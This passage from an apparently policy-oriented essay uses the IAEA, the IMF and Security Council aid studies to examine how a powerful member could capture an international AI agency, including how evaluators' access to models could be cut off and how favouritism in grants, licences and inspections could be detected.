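American export rules count international organisations as foreign persons, so the order would have covered an AI agency even if nobody in Washington had considered one. If the agency had 100 evaluators in Vienna, 45 of them American, the other 55 would have needed a licence because of their nationality, and the Americans because they were using the model from abroad. Moving everybody to a laboratory in the United States would have helped only the Americans, and only once Anthropic could tell them apart from its other users.

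If a thorough test takes two months, an 18-day interruption takes up about 30% of that time. A test completed before release would have been unaffected, as the British one was, so there is good reason to test early. But the agency could not have checked the claim that prompted the order, or the new safeguard that helped to end it. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but outsiders have to take the word of the company and of the government that had just settled with it.

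The order shut out foreign evaluators along with other people, but it doesn't look like an attempt to control them. A request in September was aimed at them. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 at the start of the month without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American bodies had access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and added, "Because they're American companies".

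That is a defensible reason, and the delay might have been short, but one state would still always have seen a model first and decided when anyone else could. In October, after British ministers had lobbied Washington, the United States reversed the policy (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, was confident of future access but said that anyone reliant on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Britain is one of America's closest allies, so an agency with Chinese evaluators on its staff could hardly expect better treatment.

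Nuclear safeguards already include an arrangement of this kind. The five nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, at facilities the IAEA selects from lists they provide, and they may withdraw material. For 2024, the agency could conclude only that the material it checked in those states had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as their agreements allow (IAEA). An AI treaty with similar terms would let the United States withdraw a model from testing just when the results mattered most.

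A stronger treaty would oblige each member to license the agency's evaluators in advance and to give notice before cutting them off. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. But a government that believed a model was leaking to a hostile army would probably break such a promise, and might be right to do so.

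An agency that never holds a copy of a closed American model can test it only for as long as Washington allows. The agency could protect itself better by keeping a copy of each model on its own machines until the test was over. But companies would fear that the file would be stolen, and UNSCOM's history would not reassure them.

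## Measuring influence that leaves no formal trace

Most of the episodes described so far came to light because somebody leaked a cable, published a letter or went to court. Ordinary favours seldom leave such evidence. If an AI agency's staff approve a weak application for computing time from a friend of the strongest member, the file will contain a plausible reason. Outsiders' best hope of detecting such favours is to compare many decisions and look for a pattern that need and merit can't explain.

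Economists and political scientists have measured informal influence mainly in loans and aid. But a powerful state's friends may deserve the help they get. A country close to the United States may get more IMF loans because it publishes better accounts, because it has policies the fund favors, or because a neighboring war has wrecked its trade. Causation may also run the other way, if a government in a debt crisis starts voting with Washington because it needs a loan. Researchers can adjust for debt and reserves, but not for factors they can't measure.

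### Why researchers study Security Council seats

Researchers needed an event that makes a country suddenly useful to the strongest member without changing its economy. Election to one of the ten temporary seats on the UN Security Council comes close. Members can't run for immediate re-election, regional groups usually agree on candidates in advance, and African states mostly take turns. A government therefore gains a vote that Washington cares about and loses it on a fixed date two years later. If its loans rise and fall with the seat, politics is the most likely reason. Researchers call this a natural experiment because rules or chance, not the researcher, decide who gets the treatment.

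The choice of members isn't random. Brazil and Japan have served far more often than Laos or Paraguay, and some governments spend years campaigning for a seat. But *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland 2008) found that income, debt, reserves and past IMF loans did not predict who won one. The useful predictors were peacekeeping troops, contributions to the UN budget and how recently a country had served.

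Temporary members rarely decide the outcome, but a state that wants a resolution passed may still buy a few of their votes as insurance, especially if they are cheap. Unanimity can also increase public support at home. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, cite research in which a unanimous resolution raised American public support for using force by six to ten percentage points.

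### American and UN aid

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) was the first study to use the seats in this way. It compares the aid each developing country received during its time on the Council with the aid it received in other years, using data on American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. American aid was 59% higher during a term and UN aid 8% higher. The American increase is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large up to one time in ten, and the UN increase could easily be due to chance.

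Kuziemko and Werker tested whether Security Council members received more aid in years when the Council had important decisions to make, since their votes were worth more then. Countries campaign for seats years in advance, so they can't know whether they will serve during a war. The researchers ranked years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Council. Members got essentially no extra American aid in the quietest third of years, but nearly 170% more in the busiest third, when their UN aid also rose by 53%. For a typical developing country, a seat in a busy year brought about $45 million in extra aid from the United States and $8 million from the UN.

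The timing of the aid also fits the bribery explanation. American aid rose in the year of the election, was highest in the second year of the term and then fell back towards its old level. If a seat had merely drawn the world's attention to a country's poverty, the extra aid should have lasted longer.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The study used logarithms, which don't exist for zero, so it recorded years without aid as $1. A country that went from nothing to $13,000, the smallest sum in the data, therefore counts as multiplying its aid by 13,000. When years without aid were left out, the increase in busy years shrank to about 40%, and members in quiet years got about 40% less than usual. Leaving those years out has a flaw too, because it excludes any country that got aid only because of its seat. The true figure is probably between 40% and 170%.

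Kuziemko and Werker also split UN aid by agency and found that the increase came mainly from UNICEF, the children's fund, which Americans have led since 1947. Members in busy years got 63% more from it. That would be the closest parallel to a captured agency, but the evidence is weak. They compared five agencies in three kinds of year, and the UNICEF result was the only one of the 15 that was significant at the 5% level. Even with no real effect, at least one of 15 independent comparisons would be significant more than half the time. Donors also earmark some of UNICEF's income, so the United States may have been directing its own money.

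### IMF programmes

Dreher and colleagues (2009) used data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 to test whether countries with a seat on the UN Security Council were more likely to have an IMF programme. In a given year, 28% of countries without a seat had a programme, compared with 34% of those with a seat. The gap fell from six percentage points to about four when they compared each country with itself in other years. Among low- and middle-income countries, which were likely to want a loan, the gap before this adjustment was more than ten points.

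The increase of six percentage points is about a fifth in relative terms, which sounds larger. Countries held temporary seats in about 465 of the 7,146 country-years in the data, so the estimate implies 20 to 28 extra country-years with a programme over half a century. If every country-year were independent, the margin of error would run from about 1.6 to 10.4 points. Programmes last several years, so the real margin is probably wider.

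The result held under many combinations of control variables, although including all of them reduced the data to 1,143 country-years. It disappeared in the year after a country left the Council. It was absent in the Middle East and weak in Eastern Europe, where the researchers think votes were too expensive to buy. They couldn't tell whether the fund's large shareholders offered the loans or whether Council members applied more often because they expected a favorable response.

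Once a country had a programme, a Council seat made no difference to the size of its loan. The study suggests that the fund's rules may limit favours on loan size. It also found that a seat had no larger effect in the years when the Council was most in the news. That fits poorly with Kuziemko and Werker's best evidence, though a programme takes months to negotiate and may be a poor way to buy a particular vote.

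Softer loan conditions, such as a looser limit on the budget deficit, are a favour too. The first count, from 206 loan documents of 38 countries between 1997 and 2003, gave an average of 17 conditions for Council members and 21 for others. Few of those countries had served on the Council, and the authors called the result preliminary. They then obtained the IMF's own monitoring records, covering up to 314 loan programmes in 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, report these averages:

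| What the IMF asked for, 1992–2008 | Council members | Other borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions per quarter | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Policy areas covered over the whole programme | 9.3 | 10.2 |

The difference in the number of conditions is unlikely to be chance and is about 30% after adjustments. The difference in policy areas could well be chance. A count is also only a rough measure of severity, because it treats closing a ministry and publishing a table as equal. The effect held for loans to the poorest countries, but for the loans that middle-income countries usually take, it vanished when the authors used only the cases with full economic data. They couldn't tell whether it vanished because of the missing cases or because economic differences explained the effect.

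Kenya is one example of the average pattern. It faced two conditions a quarter during the programme that overlapped with its 1997–98 term, compared with 3.75 to 5.25 in its other programmes. It voted the same way as the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions, and those three disagreed among themselves on the other.

A favour given for political reasons may not do the recipient much good. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found in 2010 that countries' economies grew more slowly while they served on the UN Security Council, which they attribute to aid given without proper conditions. Omar Bashir and Darren Lim replied that some of the worst performers had received no obvious increase in aid. If an AI agency waived its security requirements for a politically useful country, the waiver might leave a model poorly protected against theft.

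### Paying for votes

A seat makes a country worth paying, but the studies above don't show how the country voted. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) compiles every Council vote from 1946 to 2015 and tests the link between votes and money from 1960 onwards. Temporary members that voted with the United States got more American aid and larger IMF loans, while those that voted against it got no such rewards.

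The published version extends the result to the World Bank and finds that countries which had usually voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly received their payment as American aid, while less friendly ones received it from the IMF and the World Bank. The explanation comes from the economist Roland Vaubel, who argued that governments use international organisations for their "dirty work". A president who gives aid to an unfriendly regime has to defend it at home, but if the IMF lends the money, few voters will connect the loan with the president.

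Dreher and colleagues give Jordan as a case of the direct route. American aid to Jordan more than doubled in 2014, when it joined the Council, while IMF and World Bank lending stayed flat. Bangladesh shows the opposite pattern. In 1979 it voted against the United States more often in the General Assembly and American aid fell, but IMF commitments rose from nothing to $85 million that year and $400 million the next.

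The legislature of an AI agency's strongest member might never agree to give advanced chips to a government it distrusts, but officials who wanted that government's vote could encourage the agency to give it computing time instead. Dreher and colleagues point out that a state can do this only occasionally, because an agency that always complied would lose the reputation for neutrality that made it useful.

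The vote study has a weakness that the earlier ones don't, because governments choose how to vote, whereas rules largely decide when a country gets a seat. A government that agrees with Washington about Iraq may also have a finance minister whom Washington trusts, which could explain the loan without any bargain. The route the money took is harder to explain that way. Still, nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the money, and most resolutions pass unanimously after the bargaining is over.

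### Favours that nobody asked for

Stone has also tested his theory of informal governance on IMF records. In a study of 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000, he used monthly data to measure how strictly the fund punished governments that broke their loan conditions. According to *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2006), he found that enforcement depended on how much American aid a country received, its ties to former colonial powers and how often it voted with France. In a 2008 article, Stone found that American influence narrowed the range of conditions in IMF programmes only for countries that were important to Washington and in enough trouble to call on its help. In other cases, IMF staff had fairly wide discretion.

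In *Pleasing the Principal* (2021), Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan reached a different view of how such influence works by examining the policy reforms that the World Bank required of its borrowers. Countries that voted with the United States at the UN had to make fewer reforms, in fewer and less sensitive areas. But Clark and Dolan found no evidence that borrowers had traded votes for American intervention. They think the bank's staff, perhaps without realising it, design programmes that the United States will like.

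Loan records can't easily show whether the strongest member asked for a favour or the staff guessed what it wanted, but the difference matters for an AI agency's charter. A public register of contacts between governments and staff might discourage requests, but it wouldn't stop staff from guessing. Staff who expect a hostile budget vote need protection from the vote itself, for example through multi-year funding.

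### Reasons for doubt

The stories that accompany these statistics, the best known of which concerns Zimbabwe, are weaker evidence than the statistics. According to the journalist John Pilger, the IMF threatened Zimbabwe with new conditions after it failed to support a resolution on Iraq in April 1991, and Dreher and colleagues noted that it then supported eleven resolutions against Iraq. But nine of those votes took place in 1991, when Zimbabwe was not negotiating with the IMF, according to the same researchers' later paper on conditions. The other two votes, in August and October 1992, overlapped with the talks.

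John Bolton, who ran the State Department's bureau for international organisations at the time, told researchers that Washington had pressed Council members on important resolutions, but he didn't recall using the IMF to do it.

Two studies use Tanzania to support opposite arguments. The IMF study cites Tanzania's small, lenient loan of 1975 as evidence that the fund rewards Council members. The later study of votes plays down that loan and treats Tanzania as a friendly country that the United States paid directly, since American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million. Both readings are possible, which is a weakness of single cases. Yemen's case is harder to dismiss. When Yemen voted against the use of force in Iraq in November 1990, the American secretary of state told its ambassador that the vote would be expensive, and the United States cut off $70 million in aid to the country.

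A more basic objection is that the United States isn't the IMF's only large shareholder. Dreher and colleagues cite work by Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee in which countries that voted with France, Germany and Britain in the General Assembly got larger IMF loans, while voting with the United States made no significant difference. Mark Copelovitch's 2010 study of 197 IMF loans treated the five largest shareholders as jointly controlling the fund, with their agreement or disagreement shaping what the staff can do. Boris Yeltsin's account of a loan to Russia in the 1990s fits this view, since he said he had needed to involve the leaders of the United States, France, Germany and Britain.

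Copelovitch and Powers question the accepted view that the IMF mainly serves American policy, and their objection also applies to the Council experiment. The experiment shows that politically useful countries do better, but France and Britain also wanted votes, and the 2018 study of votes found similar results for them. Evidence that rich shareholders collectively favour certain countries would still trouble other members, but it wouldn't show capture by one state.

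Later work gives the Council experiment some support. The journal's analyst reproduced the 2021 results on votes, which checks the calculations but not whether the pattern would appear in new data. *Trading Favors*, by Maria Perrotta Berlin, Raj Desai and Anders Olofsgård, examines where World Bank projects go within a country. It finds that while a country sat on the Council, regions that shared its leader's ethnicity got more projects, and that this bias was stronger where the government's votes matched those of the United States. *Trading Favors* concludes that a government that is useful abroad gets more freedom to reward its supporters at home.

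### Japan and China

The pattern extends beyond the United States. Daniel Lim and James Vreeland used data on 24 borrowers from 1968 to 2009 to study the Asian Development Bank, where Japan has long been the leading shareholder. They found that Asian countries on the Security Council got over 30% more in loans, mostly after 1985, when Japan was asserting itself more in the bank.

Evidence about China is scarcer. Dreher and colleagues found no sign that countries voting with China or Russia in the Council got similar rewards. But neither country had much say in the IMF for most of the period, so the result is weak evidence of what China might do in an agency it led. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, in which China can block major decisions, began lending only in 2016. Its largest borrower is India, whose troops face China's across a disputed border. If Beijing is using the bank to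 reward its friends, that isn't visible in the lending totals.

In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the World Bank had hired to investigate, reported that bank staff had changed data in China's favor in the 2018 edition of *Doing Business*, the bank's ranking of business regulation. The change kept China in 78th place, when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th. The investigators linked it to pressure from the bank's leadership, which was then seeking support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive when the data were changed, denied any improper pressure, and the IMF's board later kept her as its managing director. An AI agency that ranked countries or companies by safety would face the same temptation to favor a powerful member.

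China also affects other lenders by competing with them. Diego Hernandez found in 2017 that African countries receiving Chinese aid got World Bank loans with fewer conditions. The bank seems to have softened its terms because its borrowers could turn to China instead. An AI agency competing with a Chinese body for members might likewise relax its standards without any member steering it.

### What the IAEA's records allow

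The IAEA would be the best inspectorate on which to test the method, but no published study appears to have used Council seats to examine which countries the agency helps or inspects. This is partly because of secrecy, as the detailed annual report on safeguards goes only to member states. The agency does publish its technical aid by country, so researchers could compare a state's projects before, during and after a Council term.

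Existing studies address other questions. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow used aid records to test whether IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle made countries more likely to seek weapons, and concluded that it did. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson came closer to studying influence in a 2019 article on intelligence sharing. They found that after the agency improved its protection of secrets, states gave it more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They warn that sharing intelligence gives well-informed states a subtle influence over the agency. Their data suggest that tips make inspections work better, but can't show how many targets that deserved inspection were missed because no state had an interest in naming them.

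### Using the method on an AI agency

Grants of computing time would be the easiest decisions to test for hidden influence, because an agency would probably make many of them and countries would apply repeatedly. Researchers could check whether a country's applications are more likely to succeed when it joins the Security Council, which would matter to the strongest member because the agency's findings would be enforced there. They could run the same test for seats on the agency's own board. Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker found that developing countries roughly doubled their loans from the World Bank's main lending arm while they sat on its board. But board members may simply look after themselves, so higher success rates would be evidence of the strongest member's influence only if the gains went mainly to countries that voted with it.

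Small biases take a very long time to detect. For example, if 28 in 100 ordinary applicants get a grant, a Council seat might raise a country's chances to 34 in 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 490 applications from seat-holders, even with an unlimited number of other applications for comparison. If ten seat-holders apply once each year, collecting that many would take 49 years. If seats raised the chances to 48 in 100, five years would be enough. An assessor who finds no bias after three years can therefore rule out only a very large one.

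Favouritism in licensing, such as permission to train a large model or export chips, can be measured by how long applicants wait and how many conditions the agency attaches. An agency that approves nearly everything can still favour a country by answering its companies in two weeks instead of six months. Researchers could compare waiting times for companies from the same country before, during and after that country's term on the agency's governing body. They would need the date of every application, including withdrawn ones.

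Bias in inspections is harder to measure, because there may be few inspections and the sites differ so much. The economist Gary Becker's test for discrimination can help, by comparing how often inspectors find breaches in each group. Suppose that over ten years they visit 40 sites in countries allied with the strongest member and find breaches at 12 of them, or 30%. They visit 80 sites elsewhere and find breaches at eight, or 10%. This suggests that an allied site had to look much more suspicious before the agency would inspect it. The test can mislead if the allied countries have a few flagrant offenders who would have stood out under any rule. The agency could guard against this by choosing a quarter of its inspections by lottery, which would also show how common breaches are at sites that no government has named.

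The Council experiment can't detect the favours that matter most in an AI agency, because the strongest member always has a seat, which leaves no years without one for comparison. The experiment can reveal payments to countries whose votes the strongest member wants, but not whether the agency goes easy on that member's own laboratories. To find that out, an assessor has to watch what happens when the member changes its mind, or compare inspections in its territory chosen by lottery with those chosen by staff.

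These methods require published records. Until the late 1990s the IMF kept its loan agreements secret for years, so outsiders could not count their conditions. It began posting nearly all new agreements online in 1999 and later gave researchers its monitoring data, which made the 2013 study possible. An AI agency's charter could require it to publish every application, decision and date after a fixed delay, with technical secrets removed. The records would need to include rejected applications, because researchers cannot calculate approval rates without them.

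## Hearing the states that call the IAEA a tool of the nuclear powers

Many of the states that the IAEA inspects have long complained that it serves the nuclear powers. Two overlapping groups speak for most of them. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in 1961 by governments outside the Cold War blocs, has about 120 members. The Group of 77 (G77), formed in 1964 to bargain over trade and aid, has more than 130 and usually negotiates alongside China.

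These states' joint statements are milder than one might expect. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), which Indonesia's delegate read to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 4 May, expressed "full confidence in the impartiality and professionalism of the IAEA" and rejected attempts by any state to politicise the agency's work. Individual governments are blunter, Iran above all, but the groups object mostly to the lopsided rules the agency works under and to the states that wrote them, and less often to capture.

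### Who has to accept inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes safeguards compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper for the same conference, calls on the five recognised nuclear powers to accept full inspection too. The Movement argues that this would show whether the nuclear powers were passing weapons technology to others, and would give a baseline for measuring disarmament.

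Western governments usually reply that safeguards exist to catch states diverting reactor material to bombs, and that a state allowed to have bombs has no such diversion to hide. Inspecting all its plants would cost a great deal and reveal little. The agency therefore inspects only a handful of sites in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The voluntary arrangement began as a concession to other rich states. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American competitors went free, so President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants as well.

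Nobody disputes that the rule is unequal. Nearly every state in the movement ratified it anyway, in return for access to civilian technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five powers are modernising their weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The review conference that ended in May was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document, according to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026).

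The same exemption would do more damage in an AI agency. Nuclear inspectors still have plenty to do in states without it, such as Japan, Brazil and South Korea. If an AI treaty capped the size of training runs but let the most advanced states decide what to open to inspection, inspectors would have very little left to check.

### Seats on the Board

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the dispute over Board seats through the IAEA's archives. During the drafting of the Statute in 1956, India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India nevertheless took one of the reserved seats, as the most advanced country in South Asia.

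African states had more reason to complain. On the first Board, in 1957, the seat reserved for the most advanced state in Africa and the Middle East went to South Africa, then under white minority rule. In 1961 the General Conference voted for an amendment to give the region more seats, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African state. Britain proposed inviting two African members to attend without a vote. Some governors called this "second-class membership", but Ghana and Tunisia accepted. Eight years later an American delegate acknowledged that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members".

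In 1977 African and Asian states argued that they were under-represented on the IAEA's Board. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23%, but 15% of the Board seats. Britain doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently. The Board could still act against Western wishes, as it did that year when it gave South Africa's reserved seat to Egypt. In September 1998 the delegate of South Africa, by then a democracy, told the Board on behalf of the G77 that any reform should correct the under-representation of developing countries, according to the IAEA's *Excerpt from the Record of the Board's 955th Meeting* (1998).

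The General Conference approved an amendment in 1999 that would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. Two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it before it takes effect, a number that rises as more states join. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) counted 68 acceptances out of the 120 needed. Niger and Senegal have since accepted it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*.

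The list of acceptances does not fit the simplest version of the complaint. The United States, Russia and China have not accepted, but Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan had all done so by the end of 2001. About 40 of the 70 acceptances come from Europe and only ten from Africa. India, Indonesia, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria and Kenya have not accepted either.

Some developing states may have decided that the amendment offers them too little. It would add five reserved seats but only three elected ones, raising the reserved share of the Board from 37% to 42%. It also cannot take effect until every member, including Israel, belongs to a regional group. *The IAEA and Israel*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, explains that Israel has never sat on the Board because the states of its region do not accept it into their group. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list of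 regions existed, some told him that the subject was too sensitive to touch, and others that there were several lists.

Regional groups have shut out other countries too. The Arms Control Association reports that at one time 17 members could not stand for election, partly because some groups reject newcomers to limit competition. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, waited about three decades to join a group. In 2025 it threatened to run against the Philippines for an elected seat, and the Far East group then admitted it.

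Mayhew's documents show that rich states resisted a fairer Board for decades, but developing countries that have not ratified and neighbours that exclude each other are also to blame for the delay since 1999.

### Inspection comes first in the budget

The IAEA pays for safeguards from its regular budget, which members must fund, and for most technical aid from voluntary contributions. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that safeguards take most of the regular budget. That is an exaggeration, because safeguards are the largest item but take only about two-fifths.

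Members paid 99.6% of the fund's target for 2025, so the G-77's case depends on the target being too low. For 2026 it is €98 million. G-77 and China (2025) noted that the agency had approved a further €69.3 million of projects for that year with no money to pay for them. The previous year's unfunded projects totalled about €59 million, according to G-77 and China's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). At the Board in June 2026, G-77 and China (2026) repeated that aid money was not "sufficient, assured and predictable".

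The size of this gap depends partly on how many projects governments propose, and they have an incentive to propose more than the fund can cover. The agency's own evaluators have found that projects regularly run late, most often because purchasing is slow, and more money might not fix that. Poorer members also get a discount on their share of the safeguards bill, so the budget doesn't disadvantage them in every respect.

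The G77 is right about the consequence, though. An unfunded project waits until a donor picks it from the list, so the money is in effect earmarked. The United States has funded projects this way since 2010 through its Peaceful Uses Initiative. An AI agency that paid for inspections from its dues and for shared computing time from gifts would give its richest members the same choice over which projects to fund, and the computing time would be cut first in a bad year.

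### Extra duties that are voluntary on paper

After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's Board approved a model agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol. A state that signs it must report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 140 states have one in force. The Non-Aligned Movement insists that such voluntary steps must not become legal duties. At the 2026 conference, it called the older comprehensive safeguards agreements "the universal standard for verification", in effect refusing to let the protocol replace them.

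Signing the Additional Protocol is still legally voluntary, as the treaty's members confirmed in 2010, but refusing has consequences. The agency can report only that a state's *declared* material stayed in peaceful use, because without the protocol it has too little access to rule out undeclared material. Australia won't sell uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state that has no protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, made a protocol a normal condition for selling enrichment technology. This trade pressure comes from the exporting governments, not the agency's secretariat.

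The suppliers also wrote an exception into that rule. In practice it fits Argentina and Brazil, because it accepts their joint inspectorate in place of the protocol. Brazil has long refused the protocol, partly to protect its centrifuge technology. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant from inspectors behind screens. The two sides later agreed on a way to check the uranium without a full view of the machines. AI companies would probably also object that inspecting their models would expose their technology.

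The objectors have sometimes won on smaller matters. The secretariat had begun to promote "safeguards by design", which means planning for inspection equipment when designing a reactor, and a combined approach to safety, security and safeguards. G77 members suspected that new obligations would follow. By June 2026 the secretariat had confirmed that safeguards by design was voluntary and had stopped using the phrase for the combined approach in its safety and security reports. The members could see what the staff were doing, challenge it and get it changed, which is what an assessor using Pettit's idea of domination would look for.

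### The state-level concept

The dispute of 2012–14 over how the agency chooses inspections comes closer to an accusation of capture. Under its older criteria, the amount and type of nuclear material at a site largely determined how often inspectors visited. Much of the inspectors' time therefore went to Japan, Germany and Canada, which had large nuclear industries and gave little cause for suspicion. Under the state-level concept, the staff consider a country as a whole, work out how it could make a bomb, and concentrate their inspections on the most plausible routes.

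Russia led the objections at the Board and the General Conference, with support from Iran, Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and others. They feared that politics would influence judgements about a whole country, particularly if the staff relied on tips from Western intelligence. The secretariat listed how well a state had cooperated with it as one factor, which to critics sounded like a reward for obedience. Russia was an odd state to lead the objections, since as a nuclear power it faced hardly any inspections itself.

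Yukiya Amano, the director general, answered with a report in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014. The secretariat assured states that the concept created no new rights or duties, that it applied to every state with a safeguards agreement, and that staff would use only objective, technical factors. The General Conference took note of these assurances. In a later resolution, which the Non-Aligned Movement still quotes, it added that staff must consult a state closely when planning its inspections. The agency kept applying the concept, and by 2018 it had drawn up inspection plans on this basis for about 130 states.

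Outsiders can't tell whether the assurances have held, because the plans are confidential. Under the old criteria, a government could compare its inspections with those of a country that had a similar plant, and complain if it got more. The new system probably uses inspectors better, but a government can no longer make that comparison. An AI agency would face the same trade-off in choosing which data centres to visit, and it would need to publish its criteria, if not each site's score, to keep the trust of those it visited most.

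### India and Israel

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. Indian officials justified staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty by calling its division of the world "nuclear apartheid". Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, used the phrase in the title of a 1998 *Foreign Affairs* article. South Africa, which had lived under apartheid, took the opposite course. Its last white government dismantled the country's six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and in 1995 Nelson Mandela's government helped get the treaty extended indefinitely.

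In July 2005 the United States promised to reopen nuclear trade with India, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against selling to states that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons saw India, which had built them, get the same access to fuel and reactors. The American government replied that India had a good record of not spreading its technology and that the deal would put more Indian reactors under safeguards, which it did.

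The charge of a double standard is hard to rebut. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India's waiver outside the IAEA, and Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were members. The group decides by consensus, so any of them could have blocked it. At the 2026 conference the Non-Aligned Movement denounced nuclear transfers to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not name India. A month later India read one of the G77's statements to the IAEA Board.

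The deal may also have secured India's votes on Iran. In September 2005 and February 2006, India voted for Western resolutions against Iran on the Board. Before the second vote, the American ambassador in Delhi warned publicly that Congress would probably drop the deal if India voted the other way. Stephen Rademaker, who had recently been a senior State Department official, said in 2007 that Washington had coerced both votes, although the Indian government said it had decided for itself. Statements like these are better evidence than most of the voting studies have, because they are descriptions of the bargain by current or former officials of the government that offered the deal.

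Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so has no duty to declare its nuclear material. Arab states have asked the IAEA's General Conference to call on Israel to join. Their resolution passed in 2009 by 49 votes to 45 and failed in 2015 by 61 to 43. They then shelved the proposal while they rethought their tactics, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Arab states shelve push against Israel at UN nuclear watchdog*, published by Human Rights Voices, an advocacy site that defends Israel. Western delegates argued that singling out one state would harm talks on a Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear weapons. The agency has no legal power to inspect a country that has not agreed to it, so the unequal treatment starts with the treaty. The treaty does not explain the votes, in which some developing states must have declined to support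 the Arab position.

### The groups divide when they vote

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement take a common position mainly when they are not voting. On 10 June 2026, three months into a war between the United States and Iran, the Board passed a resolution from the United States, Britain, France and Germany telling Iran to declare its enriched uranium. Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) gives the result as 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Every other developing country that took part either supported the resolution or abstained.

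Abdul Minty's defeat in the 2009 election for director general also shows that the groups' members do not always act together. Some prefer to work with Western allies. For example, Nigeria, Chile, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates joined Germany, Japan and others in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026).

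India's case suggests that pressure from Washington explains some of these votes. Other governments probably voted as they did because they believe inspections protect them. Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states have more to fear from an Iranian bomb than the United States does. A joint statement is therefore a poor guide to what a particular government wants from an AI agency.

### The argument moves to AI

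Not all of the complaints about the IAEA would apply to an AI agency. Most developing countries have no frontier AI, so inspectors would rarely visit them, at least in the early years. These countries would care about who sits on the board and whether the promised help arrives. Their leaders also have a newer opponent in the private companies that own the most advanced systems.

At the UN in September 2026, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil focused on AI companies. He accused them of running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and called a failure to regulate them "an unforgivable historical omission", according to Xinhua. He wants a strong UN, whereas critics of the IAEA mostly want inspectors to stay within narrow limits. Brazil might have to choose between these positions if inspectors asked to see its own data centres.

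Indian writers worry more about exclusion. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) describes the dialogue between Washington and Beijing as "a private room for themselves" that could set rules for everyone. It proposes that India use their rivalry to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two countries settle both terms alone. India has kept out of China's AI organisation and did not sign the September appeal for an international institution, though it belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership. It has argued, at the AI summit it hosted in February 2026 and elsewhere, that governance must not freeze the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

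African governments have put access to AI first. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy concentrates on computing power, data, skills and local languages. Governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion African AI fund, and South Africa made AI for development one of its themes when it chaired the G20 that year. These priorities are compatible with inspection, and they suggest what African states would ask for in return for accepting it.

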